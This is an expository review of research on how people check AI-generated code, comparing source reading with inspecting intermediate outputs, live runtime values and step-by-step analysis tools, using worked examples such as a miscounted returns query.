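# How people check AI-generated code: reading the source or inspecting what it produces

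## What there is to check, and what a user can look at

AI-generated code is program text that a language model writes from a request in ordinary language. The request may be for a single line in a programmer's file, a script that answers a question about a spreadsheet, or a whole web application. Some systems only return text, while others, called coding agents, edit files, run commands and tests, and return finished work. In both cases, someone has to decide whether to use the result.

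Programmers have long reviewed each other's code, but many of the people who now decide whether to accept AI-generated code cannot read it, and others can but choose not to. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the extreme case, "vibe coding", in which people state what they want and accept the result with little or no review. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) notes that such users still judge their software, mostly by clicking around in the finished application.

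### What "correct" means

Code is correct when it does what the user wanted. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) uses nearly this definition, but notes that the user's intention may exist only in their mind and that the prompt is likely to express it imperfectly. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Neither program has a bug in the usual sense, and which one is correct depends on what the user wanted.

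People don't state everything they want. Someone who asks for a discount button, for example, is unlikely to add that the discount should still be there after the page reloads. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore define verification as the user's ability to judge an output against both explicit requirements and implicit constraints.

A program can run without error and still do the wrong thing. The computer stops when an operation is impossible, for example because a file is missing or a column name has a typo, but it cannot detect an operation that is possible but unwanted. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent errors" for plausible but wrong outputs that arrive with no sign of failure. In one of its cases, the user wants two top-five rankings side by side. The program combines the two five-row tables without a rule for matching their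 rows, so it pairs every row in one with every row in the other, producing a well-formed table of 25 rows.

Vir and colleagues describe a web shop where a customer enters a valid promotional code and clicks "Apply". The program reads the cart total, multiplies it by 0.8 and displays "Discount applied!", but it never saves or shows the reduced total. The line of code that displays the message is separate from the one that should have changed the price, so a user who relies on the message will be wrong about the price.

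### Three sources of error

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched professional analysts check AI-written analyses. Their paper, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, sorts the errors in those analyses by whether they concern the prompt, the data or the calculation. More recent error lists are more detailed but fit the same three categories.

When a system misreads a request, its code answers a different question. *OGDA* (Zhang, Tsang and colleagues, 2026) lists the wrong population, time period, definition or target quantity as the usual forms of this error, and notes that the answer may still be internally consistent. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "unflagged misframing" when the system neither asks nor warns, and constructs such cases. In one, the original task is to predict the column "count" in bike-sharing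 data. The altered version has two candidate columns with uninformative names and a request to "predict value". A program that picks the wrong column still trains a model and writes a valid results file.

Code misreads data when it is wrong about what the data contain or mean. For example, it may use the wrong column or mishandle headers, missing values, units or dates. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks for a book's language in the "description" column when it is in the "details" column.

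In a faulty calculation, the question and data are right but the operations are wrong. The program might filter at the wrong stage, join tables on the wrong key, or average incorrectly. In another example from Ma and colleagues, the code should average all the reader reviews from a decade but instead averages each book's average, so a book with two reviews counts as much as a book with two thousand.

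These kinds of error can be hard to tell apart. Ma and colleagues describe a text pattern that should extract a book's publication year but instead matches part of its ISBN. They classify this as faulty implementation, but under Zhang and colleagues' definitions it would be closer to a data-parsing error. For someone checking the code, the label matters less than what they need to know to find the error. They can spot a misread request only if they know what the user wanted, which a hired reviewer may not. Spotting misread data requires being familiar with the data. To spot a faulty calculation, they need to be able to follow the steps or have a good idea of what the result should be.

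### One question, four things to look at

In an example adapted from Gu and colleagues, a seller wants to know how many products may have quality problems and asks an AI system, "How many items purchased in November were returned?" The seller uses "items" to mean distinct products. The order table has five rows, and "sku" is the code that identifies a product.

| order_date | sku | quantity | order_status |
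|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-10-28 | MUG-01 | 1 | Returned to Seller |
| 2021-11-03 | LAMP-07 | 3 | Returned to Seller |
| 2021-11-12 | MUG-01 | 1 | Delivered to Buyer |
| 2021-11-19 | SOCK-22 | 2 | Returned to Seller |
| 2021-12-02 | LAMP-07 | 1 | Delivered to Buyer |

The system first filters the table, keeping November orders with the status "Returned to Seller". This leaves an intermediate table, which the code stores under the name `returned`:

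| order_date | sku | quantity | order_status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021-11-03 | LAMP-07 | 3 | Returned to Seller |
| 2021-11-19 | SOCK-22 | 2 | Returned to Seller |

It then computes the answer with one line of Python:

```python
answer = returned["quantity"].sum()
```

The final number is 5, and it comes with an explanation: "I selected the orders placed in November that were returned to the seller and added up the items. Five items were returned." The answer the seller wanted was 2, for the lamp and the socks.

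Source reading means judging code by its text, from a quick skim to tracing each line. A programmer who reads the line above knows that it sums the quantity column. That correctly answers "how many units came back?", so the programmer will object only if they know that the seller was asking about products. The fix is just as short, `returned["sku"].nunique()`, which counts distinct product codes. The seller knows what they were asking but may not be able to read the line. The plain English words "quantity" and "sum" might be enough of a clue, though a longer program would offer fewer such clues.

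The filtered table is an intermediate output, a value or table that the program produces between its input and its final answer. A user can read it without knowing Python. The seller sees two rows and two products but an answer of 5, and the mismatch is hard to miss. Both kinds of reader can also confirm that the filter worked, since each row is a returned November order. The table doesn't show the next step, so the reader has to work out that the 5 comes from adding 3 and 2.

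The final output is the answer, table, plot or behaviour that the program ends with. In this case it is the quickest thing to read and the least informative. In a five-row table, the number 5 should look odd because only three products appear in it. But the dataset behind Gu and colleagues' example has 171 orders and 54 products, and there a 5 wouldn't surprise anyone, even a programmer. Whether the output looks wrong also depends on luck. If each returned order had been for a single unit, the same wrong line would have printed 2.

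An explanation is an account of the code in natural language. This one describes the filter accurately but doesn't reveal the mistake, because it repeats the ambiguous word "items". It reassures programmers and non-programmers about equally. A program that translated code into English by fixed rules would have had to name the column, with something like "the sum of quantity over the selected rows", which might have made the seller pause. Explanations that a model writes freely can also fail to match the code. For its experiment, *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) prepared statements in which the code computes the right result but the written claim about that result is wrong.

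In Gu and colleagues' version of the story, a fictional analyst named Alex reads the explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer of 5. He finds the mistake only after comparing results with two colleagues who did the filtering by hand.

Small changes to the example affect which kind of evidence reveals the error. Suppose the sock order has the status "returned to seller", in lower case. The filter requires an exact match and drops the row, so even the corrected line now gives 1. The code looks correct and every row in the filtered table belongs there, so the reader has to go back to the original data to find the missing row. Now suppose the data are clean but the filter joins its two conditions with "or" instead of "and". It keeps four rows, and the corrected line counts 3 products. A programmer could catch the mistake in the code, and the seller could catch it just as well in the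 filtered table, which wrongly includes an October order and a delivered one.

### Chosen inputs and attached metadata

A user can also run the program on data they choose and look at the output. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) defines "run code" as only executing the program and finding no errors, while "inspect output" requires looking at what the program produced. The most useful input is a distinguishing input, one on which two candidate programs give different outputs. On the five-row table, adding up quantities gives 5, but counting products and counting rows both give 2. With one more November return, a single LAMP-07, the three programs give 6, 2 and 3 respectively. A seller who cannot read any of the programs can still tell which number is right. A test records such an input together with the output the user expects.

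Attached metadata is information that comes with the code but is separate from the code and its output. One kind is the assertion, a condition the computer checks as the program runs. An assertion about a function's result is called a postcondition. For the November question, a sensible postcondition is that the answer cannot exceed the number of distinct products in the order table, which is 3. The answer 5 violates it, so the program stops with an error.

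The result of the check depends heavily on who wrote the condition. A system that took "items" to mean units would more likely require that the answer not exceed the total number of units ordered, which is 8, so 5 would pass. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that when an AI system writes both the code and the tests, the tests are no longer independent evidence, and the user also has to check whether they capture the intent.

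Attached metadata also includes confidence marks, such as highlighting on the code a model was least sure of, and labels identifying the author as a human or an AI. Neither contains any information about November orders. At best, they help a reader decide where to look and how closely.

Gu and colleagues group checking by the question the user is trying to answer. In procedure-oriented checking, the user asks "what did the AI do?" and looks mainly at the code and the explanation. In data-oriented checking, the user asks "does the data make sense?" and looks mainly at the tables.

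### Judging code and relying on it

A person judging code can accept wrong code (false acceptance), as Alex does, or reject correct code (false rejection). It would have been a false rejection if the system had correctly answered 2 and the seller, remembering a pile of five returned boxes, had rejected it. A check that makes people suspicious of everything will reduce false acceptances but be useless, so a fair test of any kind of evidence has to count both errors.

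Users' judgement of an output doesn't always determine whether they use it. Over-reliance is using AI output that the user should have rejected, and under-reliance is failing to use output that was good. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, and notes that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. An analyst with an hour left before a deadline may doubt the 5 and put it in the report anyway, which is over-reliance without false acceptance.

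Trust, by contrast, is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn that it can be high or low for reasons unrelated to whether particular advice is right. Calibrated trust is confidence that is high when the code is right and low when it is wrong. A good overall record does not show that a user's trust is calibrated. If nine programs out of ten are right, a user who accepts all ten without looking will be right nine times, but equally confident about the one that is wrong.

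The time it takes to look varies a great deal. The seller takes in the number 5 at a glance. The filtered table takes a few seconds to read when it has two rows, and longer when it has two thousand. Reading the code may be quick for a programmer but impossible for the seller. Redoing the whole analysis by hand would probably have caught every mistake described above, but it would have left little point in asking the AI. So anyone who has to accept or reject such code needs to know which evidence exposes which errors, to whom, and how long the check takes.

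## Reading the source: how often people do it and what it catches

Reading the source requires only the code and someone who knows the programming language. But when researchers described how they had checked a piece of AI-generated code, fewer than one in five mentioned reading it.

### How often people read the code

That figure comes from *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, which analyses a survey from the summer of 2025. The respondents were researchers who write code, nearly all of them in the United States. Each described one real task for which they had used an AI tool and then answered, in their own words, the question "How did you determine if the output of the generative AI tool was acceptable?" The survey team sorted 506 accounts by the checks they mentioned, and many mentioned more than one. Respondents ran the code in 52.8% of the accounts, inspected its output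 in 22.5%, and read the code in 19.4%. Only 2.8% mentioned asking the AI to explain the code.

The team counted only what respondents wrote down, so the true figures are probably higher. Someone who read every line but answered "I ran it" counts only as having run the code. But some respondents may have overstated how carefully they checked. Years of programming experience made no detectable difference to whether someone mentioned reading. The length of the code may matter more, since one respondent said they read less as a program grows and increasingly just run it to see what happens.

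An older survey gives much higher numbers. Liang, Yang and Myers (2024), in *A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants*, questioned 410 software developers in January 2023. They found that 74% often or always gave generated code a quick visual inspection, and 64% often or always examined its logic in depth.

| Check | Developers, January 2023: do this often or always | Researchers, summer 2025: mentioned it for one task |
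|---|---|---|
| Read the code | 74% (quick look), 64% (logic in depth) | 19.4% |
| Run the code | 69% | 52.8% |
| Consult documentation or another reference | 38% | 8.9% |

The two studies asked about checks differently, so the lower figure for reading is not good evidence that reading collapsed in two and a half years. Liang and colleagues gave developers a list of checks and asked how often they used each one, so the developers only had to recognise a habit. The researchers who took part in the later study had to come up with the check themselves, and for a single task. This difference probably lowers every figure in the right-hand column, and the figure for documentation falls about as steeply as the one for reading.

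The people and the tools also differed. Liang and colleagues recruited developers who had followed AI coding projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Most of them used GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested short continuations of what the programmer was typing. A quick look at a one-line suggestion may be enough to read all of it. Most of the researchers used ChatGPT, which tends to return longer blocks of code in a separate window.

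Interviews from 2023 also suggest that professional developers assumed they would read generated code. Tabarsi, Reichert and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs' Reshaping of People, Processes, Products, and Society in Software Development*, included the question "Do you read the code?" in interviews with 16 early adopters. The interviewees stressed that generated code needs careful manual review before it goes into a real product.

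The term "vibe coding" covers a range of habits, so people who vibe code may not be the ones who read the least code. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources. Some use the term strictly, to mean coding with little or no line-by-line reading, a sense that goes back to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's description in early 2025. Others apply it to anyone who builds software mostly by prompting, even if they review and test the result.

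*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, with equal numbers of non-developers, novices and professional developers. About 45% of the professionals said they always check generated code before using it. Some non-developers said they never check it, an answer nobody in the other two groups gave. The question was about checking in general, so the share of professionals who always read the code could be well below 45%.

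All three groups rated the code's quality similarly and agreed that it can look right but behave wrongly. Non-developers were more likely to say that they sometimes give up on debugging because they can't understand the code. Checking was also more common among people who still did a lot of programming without AI. After Fawzy and colleagues accounted for this and for how much and how long people had vibe coded, the difference in checking between professionals and non-developers was no longer significant. This is only a correlation, but people who rarely write code may check it less because they find it hard to read. Almost half of the non-developers (46.3%) never programmed without AI.

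### Matching and tracing

People who say they read the code may have glanced at it or spent an hour on it. Most people seem to start by comparing the code with what they expected to see. Fredly, Odden and Zwickl (2026), in *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling*, interviewed 19 students at the University of Oslo about a large simulation assignment. Every student who had generated code with AI inspected it, most commonly by asking whether it "looked right". Several looked for the elements they expected without following the logic closely.

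Experienced programmers also skim AI-generated code. For *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, O'Brien (2025) interviewed 14 scientists, 10 of whom also supplied logs of their conversations with AI tools. One geoscientist with 22 years of programming experience described looking for a loop in the expected place and for familiar function calls with sensible arguments, and called the result a feeling of recognition. Observational research that Fawzy and colleagues cite also found that reviewers of AI-generated code tend to scan its overall structure and pay less attention to the details.

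Matching can go wrong even with very short code. In the November returns example, a reader would expect one step that selects returned November orders and another that computes a total. The faulty program has both, so a reader who only checks that there is a total will accept it.

Tracing means working out what each line does to particular data. A reader might take the order for three LAMP-07 lamps, follow it through the filter and see that it adds 3 to the answer. They then have to decide whether three lamps of the same kind count as three items or one. The seller and the AI system disagreed on that question, and it's hard to trace this row without noticing it.

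In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to repair difficult queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. Thirteen made up concrete cases and worked out what the faulty query would return for each. Twelve looked for the SQL that carried out each part of the written request. After repairing a query, 13 traced it clause by clause and 13 ran it, so at least 10 did both.

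Participants spent a median of 5.5 minutes understanding the problem by studying the request, the query and the data, but only 1.3 minutes verifying a repair. Someone who receives code from an AI system can skip straight to verifying it, but will then probably lack the understanding that makes verification useful.

Both kinds of reading depend on what the reader already knows. One of the physics students had AI translate a program from C++ into Python. He recognised most of the result, but parts of it relied on Fourier analysis, a mathematical technique he hadn't mastered, and he trusted the AI on those. O'Brien found that scientists mainly turn to AI for programming languages and code libraries they know only superficially. People therefore often ask for code when they have little idea what it should look like.

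The amount of code also matters. In Liang and colleagues' survey, developers who had trouble understanding generated code most often blamed unfamiliar functions, closely followed by code that was too long to read quickly. The physics students who inspected their code closely also avoided generating much of it at once. Generating less at a time may be the most practical way to make sure people can read the code, although it gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive.

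### What the code can show when the output looks fine

A program may contain instructions that make no difference to the data at hand. Suppose the seller's program included this line:

```python
orders["order_date"] = orders["order_date"].fillna("2021-11-30")
```

The line gives every undated order the date 30 November 2021. All five orders in the seller's table have dates, so the line doesn't affect any table or number the program produces. But if a later version of the table contains an undated return, the program will count it as a November return. A programmer who reads the line can object before that happens. The seller could also find the problem by running the program on a table with a missing date, but would first have to think of trying that.

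Reading the source can reveal mistakes in branches that the available data never reach, such as the instructions for handling an empty file. Those mistakes can't show up in the output because the code hasn't run. Reading also shows which inputs would be worth trying.

O'Brien found a case of this in the chat logs. A research assistant had inherited an online experiment from a former colleague, including two versions of a function that checks whether participants are paying attention. She asked ChatGPT which one to use. It recommended one for its style and error handling, and she appears to have adopted it. But when a participant failed the check, one version told them to turn up the volume and try again, while the other didn't mention the volume and allowed up to two more attempts before moving on.

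Someone who tried the experiment and passed the check would have noticed no difference. The difference was visible in the code, but the assistant could not read the code when she joined the lab. The choice also affected the research because it determined which participants' data the study would include.

Readers can miss errors that are visible in the code. A psychology student asked ChatGPT to write a program that followed the signal-processing steps in a published paper. The program was supposed to smooth the signal over a time window and then merge bursts that occurred close together. ChatGPT returned about 40 lines of code in which the window was twice as long as it should have been. According to a comment, the next block merged close bursts, but its logic could never merge anything.

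This student had told O'Brien that she read generated code line by line, though she also described quickly checking whether individual statements made sense. Whatever she did in this case, she accepted the program and noticed nothing unusual until O'Brien asked about it. Someone who compared the window length in the code with the one in the paper would easily have spotted the mistake. Finding the merging error required tracing the code, and a reader who relied on the comment would have missed it.

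Deleted code is even harder to notice by reading. A life scientist gave ChatGPT about 250 lines of camera-control code and asked for a new feature. The new version left out the logic for turning the cameras on. Every line of it might have looked sensible, so to find the error by reading, the scientist would have had to remember what was missing or compare the two versions, which software can do automatically. The scientist discovered the mistake the next day from the empty output, after losing a night's data.

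O'Brien wasn't looking for failures and saw only some of the participants' logs, so three cases among 14 people suggest that such oversights are not rare, though we can't calculate a rate from them. All three involved blocks of at least 40 lines.

### Errors that look correct in the code

Reading works poorly when the code makes sense but the real data differ from the data it was written for. For example, the seller's filter drops a return whose status is in lower case, and a reader can't learn from the code how people typed the status.

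Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, saw the same problem with real users. They asked people who knew SQL, "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten participants who worked with AI-generated queries submitted one that matched "Adam" anywhere in the author's name, so it also counted people with the surname Adams, such as Douglas Adams and Abigail Adams, and returned 39 instead of 21.

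An SQL user can easily read this condition and still miss the error, because it looks like a reasonable translation of the question unless the reader remembers that the database contains people called Adams. The answer of 39 doesn't reveal the error either, since few people know how many Adams to expect. A list of the matching names would make it obvious. Live displays of a program's values, including intermediate outputs like this list, can therefore catch mistakes that careful readers miss.

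A reader can partly make up for this by treating each condition in the code as a claim about the data. The condition on the author's name works only if everyone with those letters in their name is named Adam, and the seller's filter works only if all returned orders have exactly the same status text. Reading the code is a good way to find such claims, but the reader has to look at the data to check them.

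### How many errors readers find

The classic experiments on reading used programs written by people. Basili and Selby (1987), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students search for faults using three methods. In code reading, they worked out what small pieces of the program did, combined these findings into a description of the whole program and compared it with the specification. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification without looking at the code. In structural testing, they looked at the code and chose inputs until every statement had run.

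The professionals found the most faults, and the most per hour, by reading. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well and both beat structural testing, while in the other group the three methods performed about the same. The best method also depended on the type of fault, with reading ahead on faults in how parts of a program fit together and functional testing ahead on faults in control flow, which determines what runs and when.

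Basili and Selby also asked participants to estimate what share of the faults they had found. Code readers gave the most accurate estimates and functional testers the least. This suggests that people who have read a program carefully have a better idea of how much they may have missed, which could help them judge how far to trust the program.

Even careful inspection misses many errors. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), students inspected a spreadsheet that contained planted errors. Those working alone found 63% of the errors, and groups of three found 83%. Working in groups helped, but only 2% of the researchers in the 2025 survey mentioned showing the code to another person.

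Ordinary users probably catch fewer of the errors in generated code than these results suggest. Basili and Selby's participants had a written specification to compare with the program, whereas someone who prompts an AI system may have only a rough idea of what the program should do. Participants in both experiments were also asked to find errors, while someone using an AI tool usually wants to get on with something else. They also used a thorough procedure, so the experiments provide little evidence about what someone would catch by glancing at the code to see whether it looks right.

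O'Brien cites an experiment by Kabir and colleagues that gives more direct evidence on AI-generated material. Programmers reviewed ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum. About half of the answers contained incorrect information, and the reviewers missed it in 39% of cases. The answers mixed code with explanation and came from an early version of ChatGPT, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how often people overlook errors in code today.

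### Reading generated SQL

Ipeirotis and Zheng tested whether people do well when they can see and understand the generated code. All 20 participants knew SQL and answered the same 12 questions about three databases. Ten wrote their queries by hand. The other ten used a commercial system, based on GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024), that turned each question into a query. The query appeared next to the question, and participants could edit it before running it.

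People who wrote their own queries answered 64% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% for those who used the AI system. With so few participants, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Excluding one person for whom the AI system timed out on 11 of the 12 questions raises the AI group's score to 50%. The AI users took about 31% less time per question, so the two groups had similar numbers of correct answers per hour.

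The experiment can't establish whether this was a failure of code reading. The system didn't store the queries as the AI first wrote them, so nobody knows how many errors the participants found and fixed. Many errors survived even though the participants could see the code and knew how to read it. The AI users submitted 65 wrong answers, and 34 of these came from queries that ran without an error message and returned a believable table. The same was true of 26 of the 43 wrong answers from hand-written queries.

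Recordings of 11 participants suggest one reason why writing by hand might help. Those who wrote by hand explored the tables first, whereas the AI users left much of that work to the model and concentrated on checking its query. The AI users may have had less chance to learn, for instance, that several authors in the tables are called Adams. Positive remarks during a task didn't reliably predict a correct answer in either group.

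Every question came with hints about which columns and operations to use. That makes the tasks easier than most real ones, where the reader also has to check whether the AI chose the right column.

Sullivan and colleagues set a harder reading task, but their participants knew that every query contained an error. They had up to 20 minutes per query and could use ChatGPT for three of the four queries. In 59 attempts, they finished 37 repairs, of which 13 were still wrong. Those 13 were false acceptances, even though the participants were looking for errors. Half of the participants had less than a year of SQL experience.

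Participants finished 32 repairs on tasks where they could use ChatGPT, and 23 were correct. Without it, they finished five and got one right. Sullivan and colleagues didn't design the study to compare the two conditions, but its results give no reason to think that people read code better without help.

More surprisingly, when Sullivan and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, one of the models participants used, to debug the same faulty queries on its own, its accuracy was 90 to 100%. Participants often gave it less information. Of 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL, 33 included neither the written requirements nor a description of the tables. Some people seem to have done this deliberately, because they wanted a hint and preferred to find the error themselves.

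For errors of this kind, asking a capable model to examine the code may catch more than a person's own reading. But the model in this study was given exact requirements for what the query should do, which it often lacks in practice. If the seller asks a model to check the program against the request "How many items purchased in November were returned?", it may approve the answer of 5 for the same reason the first model produced it.

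## Inspecting intermediate values while the code runs

An intermediate output, like the filtered table in the November returns example, can reveal a mistake to someone who can't read the code. But most programs display these outputs only on request, and requesting them is much easier in some tools than in others.

### From print statements to live values

The simplest method is a print statement, a line of code that displays a value. Adding `print(returned)` after the filter in the November program would show the table of two returned orders. The programmer has to read enough of the code to choose what to display, then add the print statements, run the program, and match each piece of output to the line that produced it. If the AI system offered several versions of the program, they have to repeat this for each one.

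A debugger pauses a running program so the programmer can inspect its variables without adding any lines of code. Horowitz and Heer (2026) point out in *ShellVis* that ordinary debuggers give a very narrow view of the program, and that people use them to investigate after something has gone wrong.

A computational notebook, such as Jupyter, divides a program into cells and shows each cell's output below it. Variables stay in memory after a cell runs, so an analyst can type `returned` in a new cell to see that table. But a notebook doesn't normally show what happens inside a loop or a function. It can also show out-of-date values. If the analyst changes the filter and reruns only that cell, the new table will appear above a total calculated from the old one.

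Spreadsheet users often break up a complicated formula by giving each part its own column, known as a helper column. Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *COLDECO*, automated this for AI-generated code. In their example, an analyst asks for a column of people's initials, and the AI system writes a program that joins the first letters of the first, middle and last names. The user never sees the program, but can click to split its result into parts:

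| First name | Middle name | Last name | First two initials | Last initial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher | Michael | Fleming | CM | F | CMF |
| William | | Smith | EMPTY | S | EMPTY |

"EMPTY" marks an error. The last initial is fine in both rows, so the error in William Smith's row must come from the first two initials. Another click splits those as well and shows that the program fails on the missing middle name. ColDeco also groups rows that the program handles the same way and displays one example from each group, so a user with thousands of rows doesn't have to scroll to find someone without a middle name.

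In live programming, the editor reruns the program as the programmer changes it and shows the values each line produced beside that line, so the programmer does not have to ask for them. This requires a program that is complete enough to run and some input to run it on.

Automatic reruns are dangerous if the program changes anything outside itself. Horowitz and Heer describe a script that sorts photos into folders by year. One draft moves each photo to a folder that doesn't exist yet, so the computer renames the photo after the year instead. The next photo from that year would normally overwrite it. ShellVis, their live programming tool, runs the script on a simulated version of the user's files, so the user sees the mistake without losing any photos. The simulation covers only files, so a script that sent emails would still send them. Seven people tried ShellVis and all found it helpful,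 but the study didn't measure whether they caught more errors.

### An error that only some inputs reveal

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether seeing live runtime values helps people judge AI-generated code. The researchers built LEAP, a Python editor that shows five AI suggestions in a panel. When the user clicks "Preview" on a suggestion, LEAP inserts it into their program and immediately shows its runtime values beside the code.

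One of their tasks was to find the most common bigram, or pair of neighbouring letters, in a piece of text. If several pairs were equally common, the program had to return the one that comes first alphabetically. None of the five suggestions was correct. One began with a comment stating that it resolved ties alphabetically, but the code that followed didn't do this. Here is a short program with the same fault:

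```python
def dominant_bigram(text):
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(text) - 1):
        pair = text[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
    # Find the most common pair, resolving ties alphabetically
    best, top = None, 0
    for pair in counts:
        if counts[pair] >= top:
            best, top = pair, counts[pair]
    return best
```

The first loop counts the pairs. The second goes through them in the order they first appeared in the text and keeps any pair at least as common as the best one so far. When two pairs tie, the later one therefore replaces the earlier one, regardless of alphabetical order.

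| Text | Counts | Program returns | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| agagtctc | ag 2, tc 2, all others 1 | tc | ag |
| agagtctt | ag 2, all others 1 | ag | ag |
| tctcagag | tc 2, ag 2, all others 1 | ag | ag |

On the first text, the live display shows that "ag" and "tc" both occur twice and that the program returns "tc". Anyone who remembers the rule about ties can see that this is wrong. The second text differs only in its last letter, but it has no tie, and every value the program produces is right. Someone who looked only at values on that text would have no reason to doubt the program.

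The third text does contain a tie, but the program returns the right answer by luck because "ag" comes later, so the final output doesn't reveal the fault. The counts show the tie, which might prompt the user to ask how the program chose between the two pairs. A programmer who traces the second loop can find the fault without any of these texts, provided they don't assume the comment is correct.

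### The LEAP experiment

The input that participants received contained a tie, which the live display could reveal. The most common pair was also hard to pick out at a glance, so the final answer alone was little help.

The participants were 15 students and two professional engineers. Eight used LEAP with live values. The other nine used the same editor without them, but could click a button to run the code and add print statements. Everyone had ten minutes for the bigram task and ten for a second task, which was to calculate statistics about dogs of different sizes and fill in missing values with the average for dogs of the same size. The second task used pandas, a Python library for working with tables. Two of the five suggestions for this task were correct.

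All six failures to validate the code occurred in the group without live values. Three participants submitted a wrong bigram program, believing it was right. Three ran out of time on the pandas task before they had finished judging the suggestions. One person failed both tasks, so the six failures came from five people.

This pattern could easily be due to chance. On each task, three of the 17 participants failed. If those failures had fallen at random, all three would have landed in the same group about one time in five (the reported p = .206). The experiment is too small to establish that live values prevent these failures.

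The three false acceptances on the bigram task still show how people miss this kind of error. One participant never ran the code. The other two each tested only one suggestion and didn't notice the tie or that other suggestions gave different answers. One of these two said that reading the comments was a key factor in their choice. Of the eight people with live values, five found the error by noticing that several pairs had the same count, and the other three found it by using their own test cases or reading the code. Only one person without live values found it from intermediate values.

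The pandas failures are harder to interpret. Ferdowsi and colleagues count unfinished validation as under-reliance, since these participants had correct suggestions available and didn't manage to use them. But running out of time is different from rejecting good code, and some of these participants might have succeeded with more time. One participant ran several suggestions but saw output from only one, because the others didn't end with a print statement. A notebook would often have displayed the missing final outputs. Some of LEAP's advantage on this task may therefore have come from showing any output, rather than from showing intermediate values.

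Live values changed how people spent their time. On the pandas task, the group with live values used the suggestion panel for a median of 14% of the time, compared with 30% in the other group (p = .02). On the bigram task, the figures were 25% and 37%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .14). The experimenters treat time in the panel as a measure of reading, but it probably misses some, since people could also read a suggestion after inserting it into the editor.

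Participants gave two reasons for reading less on the pandas task. The code used unfamiliar library functions, and it was hard to tell from their names what they did. Participants also saw the task as a one-off calculation that had to work only on the table in front of them, whereas they expected the bigram program to work on any text. These are sensible reasons. A program that will run only once, on data the user already has, doesn't need to work on other inputs.

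On the pandas task, the group with live values also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration, and a greater sense of success. The two groups' frustration scores didn't overlap. On the bigram task there was no significant difference, though people with live values felt slightly less successful. This was perhaps because some of them had found the error but run out of time while fixing it, so they knew they had failed, while the three people who submitted the wrong program didn't know it was wrong.

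Speed did not differ significantly between the groups on either task. On the bigram task, the median time was almost four minutes longer for the group with live values. That comparison included people who submitted a wrong program, who could finish sooner because they missed the error. When the experimenters excluded them, the median was ten seconds shorter for the group with live values.

### Splitting an analysis into steps

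Live values help a user follow code that the AI system has already written. The system can also write the code in smaller pieces, so that the user can look at each result before it writes the next one. This suits people who would rather look at data than code. Of 18 data visualisation practitioners in *Vibe Analysis* (2026), for instance, five spot-checked individual values and two looked through the code.

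Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, compared three tools, all of which used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo:

- The conversational tool listed its assumptions and then wrote and ran code for the whole task. The user could change the result only by sending another message.
- The phasewise tool first showed its assumptions about the relevant columns and the desired output, then a plan, and finally the code for the whole task. The user could edit each of these before moving on.
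- The stepwise tool handled one small goal at a time. For each goal, it showed editable assumptions, followed by the code and its result.

The 18 participants were experienced in data analysis with Python. Each completed two tasks with each tool, which made 108 task episodes. The researchers chose and altered the data so that the AI system always made mistakes without human intervention. One task was to find the five highest-rated Nivea products in a shop's catalogue. The system overlooked that Nivea had several sub-brands, and it failed to extract proper numbers from a messy column of ratings.

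Participants knew they were responsible for finding the mistakes, but in 31 of the 108 episodes they said they had finished when at least one error remained. An experimenter then gave them a hint. They needed 13 hints with the conversational tool, 10 with the phasewise tool and 8 with the stepwise tool, with 36 episodes for each. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = .606), although the order is what one would hope for.

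Participants nevertheless rated checking as easier, and felt more in control, with the phasewise and stepwise tools than with the conversational one. Several said that smaller steps made it easier to concentrate, think of unusual cases and locate a problem. People are more likely to do a check that feels easy, but these ratings don't measure how many errors participants caught.

All three tools let users open the variables that the code had created, and every participant did so. The experiment shows that experienced analysts who inspect intermediate outputs still miss errors quite often, at least with awkward data. It can't show what happens when people have no access to those outputs.

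The tools differed in more than step size. Only the phasewise and stepwise tools let users ask questions about the data in a side panel, and participants did this 82 times, mostly to learn what the data contained. The phasewise tool displayed summary statistics for each relevant column. In a task about Korean dramas, one participant saw there that some shows had the genre "Unknown", which the program should have excluded. This information came from the original data and was available before any code existed.

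### Helper columns and spreadsheet agents

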